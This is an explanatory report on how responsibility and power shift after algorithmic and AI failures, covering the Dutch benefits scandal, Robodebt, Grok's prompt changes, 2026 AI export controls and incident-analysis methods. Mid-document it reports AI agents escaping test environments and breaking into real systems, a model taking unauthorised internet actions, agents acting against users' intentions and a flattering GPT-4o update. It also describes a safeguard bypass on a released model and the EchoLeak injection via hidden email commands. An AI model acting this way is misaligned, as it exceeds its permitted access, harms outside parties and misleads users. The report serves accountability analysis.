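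In March 2017 a legal specialist inside the tax authority wrote that the authority had made errors in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her advice did not reach the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes. In August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families from the same group. A month later Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later called idiotic. Questions from MPs and from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually revealed that the problem was far wider. The Council of State changed its position in October 2019, and the government ended "all or nothing" that December. *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*, published by the House of Representatives, says the cabinet stepped down in January 2021 in the light of the inquiry's report.

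The number of victims is still in dispute. When the cabinet fell, Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) put the number at around 10,000 families, citing the inquiry. More than 69,000 people later applied for redress, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. In March, parliament's upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), published official answers that give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 recognised victims.

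That number may be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources had worked closely on the assessments. They said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be almost half the total. Internal warnings had gone unheeded, and the extra cases delayed help for people the state had really wronged. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior finance minister, wrote to parliament in July about reports of "possible" overcompensation.

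### What the algorithm contributed

The order of events suggests that the model was not the main cause of the financial ruin. Before the benefit began in 2005, the government rejected a hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. In 2009, the tax authority chose "all or nothing", although the state's lawyer had said that a proportionate approach was possible. The model came into use four years later. Even with the model, the family in the example would have owed only €96 if the authority had reclaimed just the disputed money. Without the model, officials could still have used the rule to ruin parents whom they picked in other ways.

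The model mainly affected who came under scrutiny, and it made the discrimination harder to see. It may also have reinforced old suspicions. If officials had checked foreign applicants more strictly in the past, they would have found more errors among them, and a model trained on those results would have treated foreign citizenship as a sign of error. The reviewing official did not know why a score was high, so he could not explain it to the parent or judge whether it made sense.

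The 2020 inquiry cannot show what share of the victims the model selected, because its remit excluded risk profiles. Amnesty International concentrated on the model but called it a "small but important" part of the scandal. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the scandal had been possible. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that this inquiry criticised MPs and the press for creating hype about fraud, and warned that the same thing could happen again. Risk profiling continued, and NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) shows that it was still an issue in May 2026.

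### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, similarly moved the burden of proof, but without machine learning. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight. It then compared this figure with the income she had reported while on benefits.

This method fails for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income during those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. To disprove this, people in her position needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't reply, the agency used the average.

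Staff had previously used the tax records as a reason to investigate a case, and often asked employers for details. Automation removed much of that work, and the number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* discusses Robodebt alongside systems that score people for risk, and criticises its "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts". But Robodebt's central error was arithmetical. Anyone who had worked irregular hours could have found it, but an audit for bias in a learned model would not have.

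Australia's official figures are clearer than the Dutch ones. In June 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Dutch tax authority sought court rulings on its strict interpretation and won them, while the Australian government avoided a court ruling on its use of averaging. From 2017, Australian tribunal members repeatedly found that averaging could not prove a debt. The welfare agency did not appeal, and because first-level tribunal decisions were not published, other recipients didn't learn of them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it. It did not concede that the method was unlawful until that November, in a second case, brought by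 Deanna Amato.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974. An organisation with thousands of similar cases can settle those it expects to lose and fight those that will set a useful precedent, while someone with one case cares only about its result. Automation strengthens the advantage because it produces many more cases with the same flaw, while each person affected sees only their own case.

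### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an employee who works with the system. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to the system takes the blame for something she barely controls, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them in a situation they did not understand.

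The Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her description. The car's software detected a woman crossing the road more than five seconds before the car hit her, but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for poor supervision of drivers whose job was mostly to watch a car drive itself.

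The driver doesn't always get the blame. Richards and colleagues, who studied 962 incidents, found an exception when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. After one hit a police car in California, journalists asked why Tesla could sell an unfinished system and noted that it was the third such crash. The repetition probably made it harder to treat each crash as a single driver's mistake.

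In the Dutch scandal, the civil servants who reviewed high scores were in the position Elish describes, because they had to make decisions without knowing why the scores were high. But the parents suffered most of the consequences, and the public eventually blamed ministers. Human review therefore protected the parents poorly, even though it did not make scapegoats of the reviewers.

### Who acts and who pays

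After most incidents, the responsible company responds more with statements than with payments. In *What Comes After Harm*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. They first sorted responses by hand, then used a language model to classify the whole set.

| Response | Incidents | Share | Who most often acted |
|---|---|---|---|
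| Statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Fine, ban, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| End of the product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

A statement could be an apology, a denial or an attempt to blame someone else. Affected people mostly complained or sued, and had almost no part in deciding how to repair the harm. Cases that regulators started were far more likely to have concrete consequences than private ones.

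The shares for rare responses are uncertain. The model's labels matched those of human coders for 87 percent of actions. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 2 percent of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 20 of the 65 cases. Press reports also miss private settlements, and some lawsuits were still under way when the study ended. Even so, such errors are too small to explain the gap between statements and compensation.

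Richards and colleagues looked for official responses in a different collection, the AI Incident Database. Its editors had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents as responses, but only five of these reports were official statements volunteered by the developer or operator. The others contained reactions from victims or lawmakers, or a company's answers to a journalist. One company said its customers could have adjusted its faulty program for detecting sepsis.

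Their data offer less support for the idea that powerful companies escape accountability. The same organisation had built and run the system in 45 percent of all incidents but in only 33 percent of those with a response (16 of 48, when about 22 would be expected). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. They also suggest that companies respond better to organisations than to ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people, but opened an inquiry within a month when its software harmed an organisation. This is plausible, but two incidents seven years apart are weak evidence.

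### When one company changes the answers

An operator can also gain power over people without making a decision about any of them, as Google did with its search changes in Turkey. A company that runs a chatbot can alter the answers themselves.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The modified prompt instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of every change and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

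Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the language model, saying the update had been active for 16 hours. According to the company, Grok was following outdated instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, so it copied extremist views from users. The prompts that xAI now published gave outsiders another clue, a recent line instructing Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. The company removed that line the same day.

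The promises made in May therefore helped people investigate the July failure but did not prevent it. Almost everything else known about the causes comes from xAI. Outsiders can't check whether the first change was unauthorised, or how much the published line contributed to the second incident. But even on xAI's account, one person was able to change the political content of replies across a major social network.

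The closest case in 2026 began around the new year, when X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok and users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced wider restrictions within a week. Users had asked for these images but not for the remarks about South Africa. In both cases, a decision inside one company changed what appeared on the whole network, including for people who never used Grok.

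Nobody has shown that the 2025 incidents changed what people believe. The incidents were so crude that users noticed within hours, and many of the people who saw the replies were reading about the scandal. A subtle change would be much harder to notice. For example, a company might raise the share of slanted answers on a topic from 10 to 11 percent. A tester would need about 15,000 answers from before the change, which few outsiders would have collected, and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance.

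### How long the shifts last

The Grok changes lasted hours and appear to have done xAI little harm. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after it generated insults about the country's president. But within a week of the Hitler posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for three competitors. xAI was able to make such changes before both incidents and kept that ability afterwards.

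Decisions about individuals can also be reversed quickly if many people receive them together. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a formula to set school-leaving grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. The formula lowered about 39 percent of the grades teachers had proposed. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same day, compared them and protested, and the government dropped the formula four days later. But Upol Ehsan and colleagues found in 2022 that the formula had lasting effects on students and teachers in Bangladesh, where schools use the same qualifications. Benefit claimants received their letters separately over several years, which may help explain why they had to wait so much longer for a reversal.

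Robodebt took about four years to stop, but the government then lost nearly everything it had gained. It refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. The Labor Party promised a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, and set one up after winning the 2022 election. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry helped the victims reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. If the people with unlawful debts shared both settlements equally, they would get about A$1,350 each on top of their refunds.

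The Dutch reversal has been slower and less complete. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned, but he stayed on as caretaker prime minister until the March 2021 election (DutchNews.nl, 2021). His party came first again, and he led the next government. Voters had many other concerns, including the pandemic, so the result did not reflect their views of the scandal alone. Sandra Palmen, the legal specialist whose advice was not acted on in 2017, now runs the redress programme as a junior minister.

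The state still decides who counts as a victim and how long each person waits. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for additional damage completes about 300 a month, but would need to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

Money cannot make up for some losses. Authorities took children from some of the affected families into care, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all these cases is not going ahead for now. Partly because of such consequences, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the scandal as an example of an incident with no clear end.

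The courts long upheld the tax authority's decisions but may now extend the state's liability. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government eight days later in parliamentary questions titled *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. More than 69,000 parents have applied for redress, so the cost could be very large if other children can rely on the same reasoning.

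## How responses to incidents shift power between companies, governments and the public

After an AI failure, regulators cannot restrict the system, and victims cannot sue, without evidence of what it did. The developer usually holds most of that evidence. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that for most types of incident, almost all the early signs appear inside AI companies, which have the least incentive to report them.

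Developers and outsiders may each see only part of an AI incident. If a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a poison, the developer can find the conversation in its records but can't see what the user did next. A hospital can see that people have been poisoned but not that a chatbot helped. Neither has enough information to recognise an AI incident, so Gomez and colleagues want companies to report the most dangerous events before anyone has confirmed a harm. In one case they examined, an OpenAI user carried out a school shooting. The company's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations beforehand, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities.

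The asymmetry doesn't apply to every failure. Outsiders discovered the Pravda network, for example, and the AI companies did not.

### What companies find when they look

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July it announced that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

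The review missed a fourth break-in because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out the break-in in January. Anthropic made the break-in public in September.

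Anthropic had therefore held evidence of that break-in for about seven months without noticing it. It found the first three cases after a competitor's disclosure, and the fourth while preparing to share records with outsiders. A company's access to early signs does little good if nobody has a reason to look at them. Still, Anthropic published all four cases once it knew about them, even though its incentive to report them was weak.

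Governments can produce some evidence of AI incidents themselves. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

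Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the first data they received had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no payment for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In a passage reposted by the blog beSpacific (2026), the investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

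These terms gave the public far more information than a company statement would have. But OpenAI chose the investigators, decided what they could publish and set the dates they could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. After a plane crash in the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records whether or not the airline agrees.

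METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it had already used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a May report on 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That work also depended on the companies' consent. Investigators who need that consent again next year may hesitate to embarrass the companies, although nothing suggests that METR did so.

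### What prompted the controls of June 2026

A government can gain power from a feared failure as well as an actual one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the US government's later actions to that announcement.

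On 2 June President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order ruled out treating this part of it as authority for mandatory licensing.

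A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

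An Anthropic source told Axios that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not comply, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

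The trigger was a reported weakness, not an incident. Neither Anthropic nor the officials who spoke to the press described an actual attack. In the OECD's terms, the weakness was at most a hazard, and the two sides disagree about how serious it was.

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried could write the same code. Security experts made a similar argument in an open letter covered by Fortune. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround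 that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Axios reported only that the other five companies had called officials.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, so any new evaluation must have been quick. Officials could have drawn on earlier work, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. But the government had known the release date in advance and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had not objected.

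Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested and described the tasks. Officials gave no comparable detail. The weakness looks minor on the public evidence. The case for withdrawing the models worldwide rests on tests that outsiders can't check.

### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

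Applying export controls to a chatbot was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. Part of the Commerce Department's letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country.

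The department could reply that access to a model does transfer technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from the program to its source code. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework.

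A court may never settle the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. If a judge finds nothing left to rule on, the department will still be able to send another letter. Australia's government delayed a ruling on Robodebt in a similar way.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued that it had already fixed the problem. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

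On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended work already under way. The company called for rules applying equally to every leading developer, but its own promises took effect without such rules.

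The effect reached beyond one company. OpenAI had planned to open its next release, GPT-5.6, to everyone, but at the government's request it launched the model on 26 June to a small group of partners. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics call the result a licensing system in practice, and Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order doesn't require a licence, but a developer has good reason to fear the consequences of releasing a powerful model without asking.

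The control has limits. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see models below Mythos's level as national security threats. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and doesn't reach Chinese developers. Because the government has not published the framework, the public doesn't know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

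### Do costly duties favour large companies?

Some compliance work costs a large company little more than a small one. If a required safety report costs $2 million a year in staff time, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $10 million. Large companies can gain from a rule they also have to obey, because it hurts their smaller rivals more.

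AI release controls are too new to show whether they favor large companies, but Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used when the law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 percent. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

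Regulation can burden mid-sized employers more than small ones. Francesco Trebbi and colleagues estimated what share of wages American employers spend on staff who deal with regulation. The share was highest at workplaces with about 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. Exemptions for small businesses are a likely reason. California's law on advanced AI similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

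The controls of June 2026 first affected the industry's leaders. Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had to delay a full launch. A start-up would not have the money and specialists to negotiate with several agencies at once, but it would need them only if it trained a model above the NSA's threshold. Training such a model is so expensive that compliance costs are unlikely to be what keeps newcomers out.

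The advantage of early access may be greater among customers. A large bank that receives a new model as a trusted partner can find and fix flaws in its own software weeks before smaller banks get the same tool. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get access to security tools. A published list of trusted partners would show whether they get that access.

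### Information requests and lawsuits

Members of the public can try to obtain the evidence themselves. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*) and later narrowed its request to four kinds of document.

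On 30 October the US government refused to release any of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it had found on its AI pre-release review framework. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld this document under exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. The government refused despite an agreement with a nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A judge can still order disclosure, but the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and not AI companies, so it can't be used to demand a developer's own test records.

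Plaintiffs could obtain those records by suing the companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that month, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, that the nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

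Those laws allow a court to forbid a practice, but a private party can sue only if it has lost money or property because of that practice. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023 by ruling that a group can qualify if it diverts its own resources to counter the practice. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that developing advanced AI is legally unfair and that a court should halt an industry that legislators have chosen not to halt, which seems unlikely.

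A lawsuit that doesn't achieve its main aim can still uncover information, because if it survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal records public, though state governments, which have far more resources than a nonprofit, led the most important suits.

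The November suit could also make companies less open. The plaintiffs quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives who expect their frank remarks to be quoted in court may stop making them, and the public would lose one of its few sources of inside information about the danger.

### Accountability or concentrated power

Those who want tighter control can point to the summer's disclosures that models that companies were testing broke into strangers' computers, and that one break-in went unnoticed for months. People outside the companies bore some of the risk of those tests but had no say in them. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published a week before the action against Anthropic, argued that the executive order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to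 block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Many critics of the June action accept that power too, but object that officials used it through a private letter, without a published standard or an independent review. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, and said that none was required. A company that can't find out the standard can't show that it meets it, so it has to stay on good terms with the officials who apply it.

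Some opponents reject any such checkpoint. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that even a well-designed one will become a political tool for a later administration. It would prefer developers to share new models with CAISI voluntarily a few weeks before release.

The Center for American Progress worries about the present administration. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the use of Anthropic's models, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. The center imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or secretly demanding changes to a model's answers in return for approval. Such secret changes could alter what millions of people read, as the changes to Grok did, but at a government's direction.

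There is no evidence that officials have done either. The earlier dispute makes retaliation against Anthropic plausible, but the government lifted the controls in under three weeks and also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. If the government published the test results and the standard, outsiders could judge whether it treated the two companies alike.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against hacking, this could mean patching software faster and maintaining working backup systems. Such measures help whether an attack comes from an American model, a Chinese one or a person without AI, and they don't require one official to decide who may use a model.

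Resilience has its own weaknesses. Hospitals and utilities need years and money to replace old software, while a new model can give attackers an advantage within days. Urgent patches can break systems, as may have happened at the NSA in November. Early access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders time, but it is also the part of the framework that gives officials the most say over who benefits. Congress could keep early access but limit officials' discretion. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily if the government discloses the action, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it.

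## Tracing a change in society back to an AI failure

Before anyone can assign blame for a harm or choose a remedy, they need to know whether an AI system caused the harm. The usual test is counterfactual, which means asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Accident investigators already reason this way. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on failures in high-technology systems, uses the test to separate an accident's causes from its surrounding circumstances.

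### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a chatbot tells a voter the wrong polling date and she doesn't vote. She might have stayed at home anyway, so we can't be sure the error was the cause. But the effect of the error can be estimated across a large group. If 1,000 people chosen at random get the wrong date and another 1,000 get the right one, and 55 percent of the first group vote compared with 60 percent of the second, the error prevented about 50 people from voting, although we can't identify them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) points out that a person who suffers a harm can't tell whether it is an isolated case or part of a pattern.

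The group result also shows why a single voter would struggle in court. Of the 450 people in the first group who didn't vote, about 400 wouldn't have voted with the right date either. If the wrong date made nobody more likely to vote, the chance that it stopped any particular non-voter from voting is about 11 percent (50 out of 450). Civil courts usually ask whether a cause was more likely than not, so all 450 could lose their cases even though the error stopped about 50 of them from voting.

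Whether a harm would have happened without the AI depends on what "without the AI" means. For the Turkish news sites, it could mean without the October 2024 update, without automated ranking, or without Google. The answer also depends on which harm one asks about. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the "all or nothing" rule would have ruined families even if there had been no risk model, though perhaps different ones. The model could therefore be a cause of what happened to one family without being a cause of the scandal as a whole.

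The test can also dismiss a real contribution when something else would have done the same damage. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper on the AI Incident Database, discusses facial recognition at checkpoints that Palestinians must pass through. If the human operators would impose the same harms without the software, the case may fail the database's requirement that AI be necessary for the incident. The paper proposes recording such cases as "issues", a separate category for risks of harm.

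### Taking one incident apart

The simplest way to analyse an incident is to record the failure closest to the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) did this for 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. This method works with news reports but leaves out the conditions that made the failure harmful.

A fault tree includes those conditions. The analyst needs a clearly defined harm and a description of the system. She writes the harm at the top of a page, asks what could directly produce it, and repeats the question for each answer. She joins causes with an "and" gate if all of them must be present, or an "or" gate if any one is enough. She then uses the tree to list the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the harm.

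In the Turkish case, the top event might be "an outlet loses most of its readers". That requires Google to demote the outlet and the outlet to depend on Google for most of its traffic. The demotion could come from a faulty classifier, a deliberate decision or a rule that worked as intended. Dependence on Google is part of all three combinations, so reducing it would help whichever explanation is correct. A forum post, *hazardous states and accidents*, says that accidents in general also need two things, a system in a dangerous state and unfavourable conditions around it.

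Engineers often draw fault trees before anything has gone wrong, and CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* recommends them to managers of AI projects. Mylius (2024) tried a faster approach on past incidents in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, using language models to infer possible causes from the reports. This could cover thousands of incidents, but the results are only hypotheses, because a news report rarely contains the evidence needed to choose between the possible causes. A fault tree also omits any cause the analyst didn't think of, and it represents feedback loops poorly, such as when a newsroom loses readers, then income, then reporters, and then more readers.

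Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, link each possible cause to the records that could confirm it. Their framework is for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An investigator looks for three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from the way the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden commands.
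- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan.

The investigator then checks these possibilities against the developer's record of recent changes, information about the tools, and logs of the agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. This produces a chain of causes, often with a possible remedy for each.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Researchers had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a cause of each kind, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway. Full records don't always identify the cause either. After an update in April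 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

The framework's main weakness for harms to society is that its evidence covers only the agent's actions. Investigators can learn from logs that a chatbot gave a false answer, but not what the reader later believed or whom she told. People may also not notice slow harms until after the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before the Turkish parliament questioned Google.

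### Mapping the surrounding system

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method from safety engineering for finding harm that arises from the way parts interact, even if none of them breaks. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and to whom.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.
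3. For each control action, ask what would happen if someone failed to take it, took the wrong action or acted at the wrong time.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

In the Turkish case, the loss would be the public's access to independent news. Google controls the rankings and can see what people click, but the outlets could not establish steady contact with the company. One unsafe action would be leaving an update in place after it had cut off much of a country's independent press. Google could do this if it monitored only whether searchers found something to click, because they might be satisfied with other sites. The diagram would show the missing feedback channel from the outlets to Google without anyone having to prove that the software malfunctioned.

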